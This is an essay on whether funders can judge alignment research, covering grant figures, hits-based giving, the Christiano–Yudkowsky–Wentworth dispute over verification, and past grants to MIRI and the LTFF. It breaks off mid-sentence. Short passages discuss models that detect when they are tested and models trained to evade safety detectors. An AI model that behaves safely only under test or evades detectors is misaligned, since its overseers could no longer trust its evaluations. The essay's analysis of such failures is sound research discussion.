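# Can funders judge the quality of alignment research?

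## How alignment research is funded and why feedback is weak

Alignment research is the attempt to make advanced AI systems do what their developers and users intend. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a UK government press release of February 2026, describes the aim as making these systems act reliably as intended, without unintended or harmful behaviour. AI companies do some of this research themselves. Much of the rest depends on grants because nobody buys the results, so a fairly small number of people decide which ideas get funded.

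People disagree about whether funders can tell good alignment research from bad before events show which is which. A funder judges reliably if it picks demonstrably better than chance, even if it is wrong about some grants.

Alignment research is broadly either empirical or theoretical. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing AI models. For example, they might train a model to hide a bad habit and then test whether their tools can find it. Alignment theory is conceptual or mathematical. Researchers in one branch, agent foundations, study idealised reasoning and goal-directed systems, including what it means for a system to have a goal and when a system would let its operators switch it off. An experiment can give a result within weeks, though the result is about a present-day model. A theorist can spend years on a definition and find that colleagues still disagree about whether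 it was the right thing to define.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It announced its change of name from Open Philanthropy on 18 November 2025 and kept its mission (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Only part of that money pays for alignment research. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, funds alignment research at Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on both theory and experiments.

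A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. So a lot of money depends on the judgement of individuals.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) operated on a much smaller scale. EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that housed it, reports more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The LTFF closed in August 2026. By then, other funders were supporting similar work, its managers had other work they thought more valuable, and the unusual grants they liked best had created legal trouble for their host organisation. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and other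 projects aimed at the long-run future, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million more will seed a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and expects its grants to typically be below $150,000.

The managers could also have handed over the name. They did not because, as one of them explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and a different team had not yet earned it. If that is right, a donor who trusts a fund because of its past grants needs to check whether the people who made them still work there.

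The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and chooses grants by combining several evaluators' valuations of each applicant. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), it allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI. SFF expects to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, which also has to cover climate change and animal welfare.

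Governments have been smaller funders so far. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million. It made its first awards in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. Only part of this money is public. The UK government attributes £5.6 million of it to OpenAI and lists Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds among the backers.

Newer money may soon change which funders are largest. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy will direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026, and that the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, will direct about $250 million. Many of the bulletin's estimates are guesses based on public information.

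### What a funder can find out

In a feedback loop, people see the results of their decisions and use them to make better ones. Malaria funding has a fairly good feedback loop. A programme that hands out bednets can compare infection rates in places with and without nets, and funders can use the results to decide where next year's money goes. Coefficient Giving also funds this kind of work, and cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that its grants for nets, vitamin A and similar measures have saved over 100,000 lives. No one counted those lives one by one, but there are infections and deaths to estimate from.

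Nobody can produce such a figure for alignment because the disaster the research aims to prevent has not happened. If it never happens, people will still argue about which grants helped and whether the danger was real, and if it does, it may be too late for anyone to use what they learn.

Funders of alignment research do get some feedback, but how much depends on what they are trying to judge. A small grant illustrates the limits. In July 2023 Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, received $25,000 through Manifund, a platform that gives individuals budgets to grant as they see fit. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that he used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model.

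The work was completed, and anyone can download the library to check. Funders learn within months whether work was done, and they can make its completion a condition of a grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and on how much computing power the organisation needs. A funder can check both conditions within a year or two, but neither measures progress on alignment.

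**Is it correct?** Other programmers can run Bloom's code and look for errors, and other laboratories can repeat an experiment, but both take time and need an expert. Theory is sometimes easier to check than its reputation suggests. Resolution argues that theoretical research has "access to more sources of ground truth than empirical metric climbing", which means raising a score on some test. The argument is sound for mathematics, because a proof is either valid or invalid and software can now check many proofs line by line. But a good part of alignment theory is not yet mathematics, and software can't check whether a proposed definition of "goal" captures what matters about goals.

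**Does it bear on the risk?** Interpretability researchers use SAE Lens widely, which shows that they find it useful, but we don't yet know whether tools like it will let anyone detect a dangerous intention in a much more capable system. Similarly, a theorem may hold only under assumptions that no real system meets. Funders therefore have to rely on informed opinion, and the field is preparadigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet agree on its main problems, methods or standards of success. As a result, the answer a funder gets depends heavily on which experts they ask.

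Alignment research changes the outcome only if the developers of some future system use it, it makes the difference between a bad result and a good one, and nobody else was about to do the same work. Bloom might have found other money, or another programmer might have written a similar library by the winter. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so there is nothing to compare the actual outcome with.

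Feedback therefore gets slower and vaguer with each of these questions, and there is almost none on the last, which is the one donors care about. Failure is also hard to interpret. Resolution says it hopes either to speed up alignment or to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and a well-documented obstacle could be worth as much as a method. A funder therefore cannot measure its mistakes by counting the projects that did not work.

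Funders can watch for signs that usually go with good work, such as citations, adoption by other researchers or later grants from other funders. Lightcone Commons, which helps donors choose what to fund, concedes that there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling high-quality grants from low-quality ones, and that even fewer are hard to game. A subtler danger is having good feedback only on easy questions, such as whether grantees finish their work and make few errors. A grantmaker can get steadily better at backing people who do both and mistake this for getting better at reducing risk.

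The LTFF partly addressed this by relying largely on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations and only a minority on grants. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* argues that full-time grantmakers get little contact with technical work and rarely develop a deep understanding of any area without many years of prior experience. This seems plausible, though first-hand experience mostly helps people judge whether work is sound and helps only somewhat in judging whether it matters.

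### Hits-based giving

Many funders in this field accept weak feedback in order to pursue the opportunities they want. The classic defence is *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organisation was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough. Expected value here means the good a project would do if it succeeded, multiplied by its chance of success. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so a funder who cares about the total should not prefer the safe one.

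He then gave reasons to think the risky kind will often do more good overall. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was by one account the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success of that size could make up for a great many failures. Philanthropists, unlike companies and governments, also need neither a profit nor the approval of a wide public, so they have an advantage in funding early and odd ideas. He also pointed to venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the return.

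A funder therefore should not insist on strong evidence beforehand. Good evidence is expensive, so an idea that already has it has usually had generous backers too, and a rule demanding evidence would steer money towards places where it adds little. Requiring expert consensus has the same drawback. Karnofsky thought it a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with the funder, but he wanted the funder to be able to take a side where experts disagree. He also did not expect to justify every grant convincingly in writing, because ideas that are easy to explain to outsiders tend to have other supporters already.

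The argument is good as far as it goes, but he saw that it has an awkward consequence. At the moment of funding, an ideal hit looks to most people like a poor decision based on speculation and the enthusiasm of a few friends, and so do actual poor decisions. An outsider reading a list of grants can't tell a skilled hits-based funder from a careless one, and the funder may not be able to either. The historical cases don't help much because they are a selection of winners. They show that large hits occur, but not how many similar bets failed or whether anyone could have picked the winners in advance.

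Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 4 of which would turn into hits, and can back 20. If it chooses at random, it will find 0.8 hits on average. A funder that finds 2 has done two and a half times as well, even though 18 of its 20 grants failed. To break even, a funder that finds 2 hits needs each to be worth ten times the cost of a grant, compared with twenty-five times at the random average of 0.8.

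But drawing from a hat does well quite often. The chance that it misses all four hits is (80 × 79 × 78 × 77) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97), or about 40%. It finds exactly one about 42% of the time. That leaves about 18% for two or more, so nearly one in five funders with no skill would match the good result. A single round cannot show that anyone has skill. Four hits over two rounds would be better evidence, since random picks would do that well only about 5% of the time. For six hits over three rounds, the figure is about 2%. By then the funder has made sixty grants, all of which must be old enough for their results to be visible, and even a skilled funder will have unlucky rounds.

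The calculation also assumes that someone can later identify which four proposals were the hits. People could measure the Green Revolution's results in harvests. In December 2016, Peter Wildeford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of how often such giving succeeds and offered $1,500 for carrying it out. In alignment, counting the hits is the hard part. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme because giving is hits-based. Its leading example is the $143,000 its grantmakers gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Treating the grant like an investor's stake, Manifund reckons that it has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the programme had spent in total.

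The price in that calculation comes from Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant, which reflects another funder's forecast about the same people, made before anyone knows whether their research will reduce the risk. The early grantmakers may well have chosen brilliantly, but the grant doesn't establish that. Hits-based giving can tolerate a very high failure rate, but funders still need some ability to select grants and some way to recognise a hit without relying on the next funder's judgment.

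## Is good alignment research easier to recognise than to produce?

Most people can see that a bridge stands without knowing how to design one. If alignment research is similar, a funder can recognise a good paper without being able to write one. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks it is similar enough, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disagrees. They were mostly arguing about whether people could safely rely on alignment research written by AI systems, but a funder reading proposals faces a milder form of the same difficulty.

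### The case that checking is easier

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster. Christiano writes that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every area of research and development, and he sees no good reason to be confident that alignment is different.

When a reader asked for examples, he began with fields he had worked in. He said a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they could never have had, even before anyone has made it precise. In machine learning, judging a paper often takes more than reading it, such as checking the code or seeing an independent replication, but that is still much less work than the original research. He thinks the same is true of philosophy papers and alignment ideas, especially if their authors have to justify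 them, though he grants that the evidence is less objective. Elsewhere he placed alignment between mathematics, where checking is far easier, and subjects where everything rests on complicated judgements.

He expects that in a short evaluation, fooling the reader is easier than doing good work, but that this changes when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics point out flaws. A grantmaker with one afternoon per application is closer to the short evaluation.

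Christiano also warns confident critics that a flaw in one version of a project doesn't doom it, because later researchers will choose the details and only one version has to work. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether those researchers could repair the flaw. His objection to hasty rejections is fair, but it makes a funder's job harder than his general argument suggests. Guessing what a research group will manage to fix over three years is more like forecasting than like checking a finished proof.

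### The case that bad proposals persuade

Yudkowsky accepts that in most fields checking work is easier than producing it, because people can either try a thing and see whether it works or judge it against criteria they understand. He thinks alignment offers neither option. Nobody can test a method for controlling a superintelligent system and be sure of surviving a failure, and the systems that are safe to test don't behave like the dangerous ones. Researchers also have no agreed criteria. Readers are left to go by whether a proposal convinces them, and a bad proposal can convince capable readers. Yudkowsky has watched other people fall for arguments that would not have fooled him, and he concludes that some other argument would probably fool him too.

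He once imagined Open Philanthropy being badly wrong about when advanced AI will arrive and running essay contests to find its mistakes. In his example, the judges always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than they thought. More contests would not help, because the judges hold the mistaken belief themselves.

His other evidence is the field's history, in which he and Christiano make their cases, other people argue about them, and nobody can work out who is right. The off-switch problem is an example. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, and his co-authors proposed that an AI should stay uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do, so that it would treat an attempt to switch it off as a reason to shut down. Yudkowsky and others think they have refuted the proposal, but Russell apparently disagrees. A funder considering more work on the idea therefore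 can't find out whether it has failed just by asking the experts.

Long disagreement like this shows that many clever people are misjudging something, since contradictory views can't both be right. It is weaker evidence that their judgement is no better than chance, because people argue about the hard cases. Two experts who have disagreed for a decade about one proposal might still agree that fifty others are hopeless.

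Some people put Yudkowsky's worry as a counting argument. Suppose that, of all possible documents of a certain length, 2²⁰⁰ would look to a human reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and only 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A promising document drawn at random then has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being right. A much better reviewer, who narrowed the promising ones to 2¹⁵⁰, would still face odds of one in 2⁵⁰. The exponents are invented, though, and researchers don't write proposals by drawing documents at random. Christiano objected that the argument applies just as well to human researchers, which would mean that almost everything they write that looks good is persuasive but wrong. He thinks this is only partly true. An honest researcher's reasons have some connection with the truth, and a reviewer can examine them. The argument is stronger when authors aim to please the reviewer, as grant applicants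 do to some extent.

How much it helps to recognise good research depends on how many weak proposals also get through. If a pool of 100 proposals contains 4 hits, a reviewer who approves 3 of them and 17 of the other 96 makes 20 grants, of which 15% are hits. Random choice would give 4%, so she does well even though most of her grants go to weak proposals. Now suppose applicants learn what she likes and half the weak proposals get past her. She still approves 3 of the 4 hits, but they are now only about 6% of her 51 grants, so she has lost most of her advantage over random choice.

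### The program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputes the general claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. He traces the intuition to what computer scientists call NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A sudoku solution, for example, takes a minute to check and much longer to find. But this class is defined by easy checking, so examples from it don't show that checking is easier in general.

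His counterexample comes from outside that class. Writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops, is trivial, because a program that prints a word and ends will do. But deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible. Suppose someone had a checker that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, it would halt if and only if it didn't halt, so no such checker can exist.

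The mathematics is right, but it applies only partly to grantmaking. A funder doesn't have to judge every possible program and can reject any it can't follow. Several people made this point in reply to Wentworth, saying that a reviewer can reject any program that comes without a readable proof that it halts. Another commenter gave a more practical example. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may find it very hard to tell that it has exactly two prime factors. The difficulty mostly disappears if the author provides the factors. Most people would need a while to factor 8,633, but they can check in seconds that it is 89 × 97.

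Wentworth answered that checking gets hard when someone may be trying to get past the checker. Writing a secure program, for example, takes less effort than confirming that someone else's has no security flaws. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss some errors. If missing an error carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. His opponent replied that nobody would dare to write papers under that rule either, and that even a security flaw that is hard to find is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. That is a good argument for paying critics, but as another participant noted, fixing each flaw that critics find doesn't show that none are left.

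Missing a flaw is less serious for a funder than for a company deploying a very capable system. The funder wastes a grant, but the company may not get another try. So even if Yudkowsky is right that nobody should trust a finished alignment scheme just because it survived review, funders could still pick grants much better than chance.

However, insisting on checkable work can discourage research on vague but important questions. A grant usually comes before the work, so the funder has no proof to inspect and can only ask what the applicant expects to be able to show. Applicants whose questions are still vague will struggle to answer, and some will switch to questions with easily checked answers.

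### Streetlighting

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth calls this drift streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He illustrates it with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He soon has some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

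Alice's funders would have been right to stop paying for work that was making no progress, and Bob is making progress on something. But if funders repeat these decisions across a field, most of its researchers end up working on problems where they can get results, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth adds that newcomers often flinch from a hard problem when they can't see where to start, and justify it afterwards.

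This is also why he distrusts expert consensus in a preparadigmatic field. In the comments on his *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), Wentworth argued that typical researchers, rather than the best ones, determine which ideas spread. The best psychologists may have known enough statistics to recognise a bad study, but typical ones did not, and the field filled up with popular findings that failed to replicate. Cancer research also produces plenty of useless work, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments help, and alignment has no equivalent test. Wentworth compares the situation to a farmer who ties a ribbon round the tree where a leprechaun's gold is buried, then returns with a shovel to find a ribbon round every tree. A politician who defers to the field's leading names will therefore fund whatever is popular.

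Wentworth thought private funders had done better because most of them understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was fashionable. This is weak evidence, because noticing early that a problem matters is a different skill from telling good solutions from bad ones. Wentworth also had a grant from the LTFF at the time, so he was not a neutral observer. One commenter, who had talked to funders, said that they mostly went by superficial markers and rarely looked deeply into technical details, so spreading the money more evenly would probably not be much worse. Someone in the same discussion raised a question with another commenter that also applies to Wentworth's view, asking why private funders would be better than public ones at telling good alignment research from bad, if there is a way to do it.

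Few people dispute that researchers drift towards easy problems, but they disagree about whether this is a mistake. Christiano agrees that many projects miss the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to whatever is most tractable. Wentworth openly assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, and refers readers who disagree to earlier essays. His story explains how streetlighting could take over a field, but he concedes that researchers would drift the same way if the easy problems were the right ones.

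One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. Suppose solving a hard problem would do fifty times as much good as solving an easy one, but a newcomer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving the hard problem and a one-in-ten chance of solving the easy one. Working on the easy problem then has twice the expected value. Wentworth is right only if the easy work is worth very little, and the story of Alice and Bob gives no reason to think it is.

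Critics of the funders are also in a weak position because they seldom judge research themselves. One participant in a later discussion observed that Yudkowsky, Wentworth and Nate Soares of MIRI had recently spent little or no time assessing research. Another replied that doing so would be a poor use of their time while nobody allocates money based on their verdicts, and that they have written at length about which kinds of research they think are good. That is a reasonable excuse, but donors still have no record of the critics' choices to compare with the grantmakers'.

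The same participant thought funders lacked good proposals more than they lacked judgement. There is a little evidence for this from Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 funding round. According to an applicant who commented on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, the round drew 600 applications asking for about $150 million and had $5 million to give. Another commenter estimated that only $2 million to $3 million of the requests were of high quality, which would mean the round had more than enough money for the good proposals. But the estimate's full range was $25,000 to $25 million, so it is very weak evidence. The claim that good proposals are scarce also relies on somebody's ability to recognise them. And researchers write the proposals they expect someone to fund, so a shortage may partly reflect what funders have asked for.

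### Experiments and theory

Empirical alignment work seems easier to judge because experiments give results quickly. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can build toy models of alignment failures, and they have standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, so a project can fail visibly and its funder can learn from that. But Christiano grants that researchers get no clear feedback on which toy models are the right analogies.

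Wentworth sees that concession as the whole problem. He argues that feedback is worst where the danger is, because people will deal with the dangers they can see coming even without special research. This seems too strong, since people have failed to prevent many dangers they saw coming. He does accept that interpretability, where feedback is often good, can lay foundations for the harder parts. Yudkowsky likens drawing conclusions about strong systems from weak ones to trusting someone with all your money because their investment strategy worked in a toy model.

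The inference is weaker still if a model can detect when it is being tested, as some recent models show signs of doing. If a new training method reduces bad behaviour in such a model, researchers have to ask whether the method made the model safer or just better at detecting tests.

Researchers can make a detector somewhat harder to fool by keeping it out of training. A model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. The model has much less opportunity to learn this if researchers use the detector only to check finished models, and try a different training method when it flags a problem. Even then, researchers who try enough methods may eventually produce a model that the detector misses by chance. Still, a grantmaker can ask applicants whether they plan to hold a detector back, and doesn't need to be a specialist to understand the answer.

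In theoretical work, correctness has become the easy part, because AI systems can now write difficult proofs and proof checkers can confirm them. Judging whether a theorem is relevant to alignment is no easier than before. Yudkowsky says that anyone who could state the theorem an alignment proof needs to prove would already have done nearly all the work. Without that statement, readers have to trust an informal explanation of what the theorem means, which is where he expects the mistakes to be. Funders may even have more to read, since correct but unimportant theorems are now easy to produce.

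Wentworth thinks checking is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have robust definitions of the things they study. Alignment does not have them yet, and he sees finding them as the purpose of agent foundations. Christiano replied that robust definitions are much easier to recognise than to invent. If he is right, funders could judge even this kind of theory fairly well once it exists, but that doesn't help them much in choosing whom to pay to look for it.

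Funders of experiments have more chances than funders of theory to learn within a year that they backed the wrong project. Theory funders can be more confident that a finished result is correct, but they may wait much longer to see anyone use it.

### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between "easier" and "easy". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. A commenter objected that the actual claim is only that checking is easier than producing. Wentworth answered that a single property that people need to survive and can't easily verify is enough to cause trouble. These points can all be true. Funders can beat chance if checking is somewhat easier than producing, but a company that wants to hand alignment over to an AI needs to be able to check every property that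 matters.

They disagree more deeply about the value of partial progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk from alignment, narrowly defined, at about 10% and supposed that very good work might cut it to 5%. He thought one extra person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction, or a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the disaster, which he called "a good deal". On that view, Bob's small results may be well worth a grant. Wentworth thinks that work that doesn't address the bottleneck contributes almost nothing, however much of it there is. A funder has to take a side on this before it can say what a good proposal looks like.

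Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what would show that someone has good judgement. Yudkowsky relies on intuitions that he believes experience has borne out. Christiano replies that, if so, Yudkowsky should make better predictions than people who don't share those intuitions, and offers to compete with him at forecasting. Grantmakers could test their own judgement in the same way by writing down which results they expect to replicate and which tools they expect other laboratories to adopt. But the predictions that would best settle the dispute are about systems nobody has built, and Christiano himself expects people to depend on careful reasoning rather than feedback for some of the highest-level questions.

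## How funders' judgements have held up

Grantmakers rarely publish judgements of alignment theory in enough detail for anyone to check them years later. Open Philanthropy did in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give MIRI, whose staff worked mainly on agent foundations.

### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

MIRI submitted five results that it thought particularly noteworthy, all from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to settle by computation. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

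The four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and why it might matter. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

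Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper impressed its outside reviewer. Together, the five results looked like what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the technique behind today's language models.

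Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but still gave $500,000 because it was unsure of its assessment, few other funders were likely to support such unusual research, and MIRI had been early in explaining the alignment problem. Part of the money also compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Even after this careful review, Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, so the size of the grant was almost entirely discretionary.

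MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence that it had made little progress. Suppose Open Philanthropy had started with a 50% chance that MIRI had made substantial progress. If reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time when it had and 95% of the time when it hadn't, their verdict should lower that chance only to about 46%. If the 80% were instead 30%, and the 95% stayed the same, the chance should fall to 24%. Nobody knew which figures were closer to the truth. The reviewers were unimpressed, as MIRI had predicted, but a group that had made little progress would also have had reason to predict this.

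The outside reviewers also never saw MIRI's fifth submission, logical induction, which mattered most to the next decision. Logical induction is a method for learning reasonable probabilities for mathematical statements before anyone can prove them. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. In 2017 a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety reviewed the work very positively. Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

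On balance, its advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical. It claimed only that the case for MIRI's research having "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" was now much more robust. That is a reasonable argument for a hits-based funder, but one enthusiastic expert is weak support for it, especially when the funder had previously found nobody comparably qualified who was as excited about the work.

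Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, including a later top-up, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy added $7,703,750. A committee set both amounts by combining its members' judgements. Both write-ups describe the basic pros and cons as similar to before, and neither mentions the in-depth reassessment that Open Philanthropy had expected to make two years after the first grant. The four grants totalled about $14.6 million, and the largest followed no published improvement in Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research.

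One critic objected that all four of the 2016 advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Open Philanthropy had apparently not sought similarly sceptical advisers before its grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked. A defender replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better. The critic responded by listing other people who wrote on MIRI's research forum. Christiano was the most optimistic of the four, which may mean the others had missed something. But most people who know agent foundations well have chosen to work on it, so a panel of them would have been biased the other way.

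Later events could have counted against the sceptical advisers' view of the work's relevance, but it has held up fairly well so far. The most capable AI systems have come from deep learning, and logical induction has not become a standard tool for making them safer. In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This doesn't show that the mathematics was poor, and a defender can point out that other approaches haven't solved alignment either.

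### What the Long-Term Future Fund relied on

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made many more decisions and spent far less time on each. One of its managers estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score passed a threshold, which rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 by August 2023.

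The fund raised its threshold in late 2022, mainly because money became scarcer while applications improved. It estimated that the new threshold would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Whether a middling proposal was funded could therefore depend as much on when it was submitted as on its quality. The fund invented examples of grants that would pass at a threshold of 2.0 but not at 2.5. One was $85,000 for a computer science graduate to move into agent foundations, after an earlier grant for training in machine-learning safety had led to little.

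In principle, a fund can test its judgement by comparing its scores with what grantees later achieve. The LTFF's scores were poorly suited to this because managers mostly tried to estimate whether an application would reach the threshold, and didn't score carefully when the answer was obvious. A brilliant proposal and a good one might both get a quick 4. One manager guessed that the team explicitly calculated a grant's value in only 5% to 20% of cases.

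The fund's payout reports, which list its grants and often give the reasons, are more informative. They show that managers relied heavily on references and past work when judging theory. In 2019, for example, Wentworth received $30,000 to develop a theory of abstraction, meaning how an agent can reason about the world without tracking every detail. Habryka (2019), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, said the main reasons were strong testimonials from alignment researchers and positive comments from leading researchers on Wentworth's posts.

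In 2021 Wentworth received another $35,000 to test whether AI models tend to learn the same natural concepts that people use. Four of the six managers gave the grant the maximum score. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021*, Evan Hubinger, the manager who wrote up the grant, found the project exciting but would have supported it even if he hadn't. He thought researchers with a good record should have "a sort of tenure", so that they could pursue ideas other people didn't find promising. He also cited the enthusiasm of two MIRI researchers, and called MIRI's staff a good reference class for judging agent foundations research. Later that year, a private donor gave Wentworth a third grant, of $50,000 for general research, on the fund's recommendation. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, again explains the grant mainly by his past work.

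Alexander Turner's grant is more surprising. He was working on impact measures, which define how much an AI changes its surroundings so that its designers can limit the change. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Oliver Habryka explained why he recommended giving Turner $30,000. Habryka admired how Turner had taught himself the subject and published his ideas early, but thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems. He said he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant without the endorsement of other researchers who were excited about the approach. By September 2020, Turner's work had made Habryka more open to it, although he was still sceptical.

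Habryka deserves credit for recording his doubts, because readers can see that he later changed his mind. Tenure is also a sensible policy if past work predicts future work. But both approaches postpone the difficult judgement. If the fund trusts Wentworth because of his earlier posts, someone, usually another alignment theorist, must have been able to tell that those posts were good.

The same 2019 report lists three more $30,000 grants for theoretical work. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended them, wrote that he found the directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the applicants. He had co-founded a company with one of them. MIRI's researchers were to assess the quality of the results. Three years earlier, Open Philanthropy's advisers had been unimpressed by most of MIRI's own theory, so the two funders relied on judges who disagreed about what good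 theory looked like.

Funders also relied on each other's judgements. When the LTFF gave MIRI $50,000 in the same round, Habryka listed support from Open Philanthropy and several other funders he trusted among his reasons. Open Philanthropy had increased its own support in 2017 largely because of one review. A donor who saw both on MIRI's list of funders might have mistaken them for independent endorsements.

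The pressure on managers' time increased as the fund grew. In 2020 it made 34 grants from 211 applications. According to Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), it made 263 grants from 878 applications in the year to March 2023, worth about $9.1 million. Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund. By default, one manager looked at each application, and Bergal, who chaired the fund, was the second reader. She described the fund as changing from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The fund later became more selective, with an acceptance rate of 19.3% according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024), compared with about 30% in the year Bergal described.

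Bergal mainly regretted the slow and unreliable service to applicants, and had no particular reason to think the quality of the grants had declined. Rebecca Kagan, another former manager, worried more about selection. She wrote that managers relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew of were much more likely to get money. They also tended to follow Open Philanthropy's view of larger organisations because they lacked the time to form their own. The fund could easily have missed good researchers outside those networks, and a review of its grantees would not reveal that.

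### Checking the grants afterwards

The LTFF had no regular programme for checking what grants had produced after the money was spent. One manager said he expected to look closely at grantees' past work when they applied again. This takes little extra work, and the review can inform the decision on the new application. But people whose projects collapsed are less likely to reapply, so managers would learn most about the grants that had gone well.

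In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to cover all the grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund had made them. He searched the web and two online forums for each grantee and compared what he found with what he thought the grant was meant to achieve. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 as follows.

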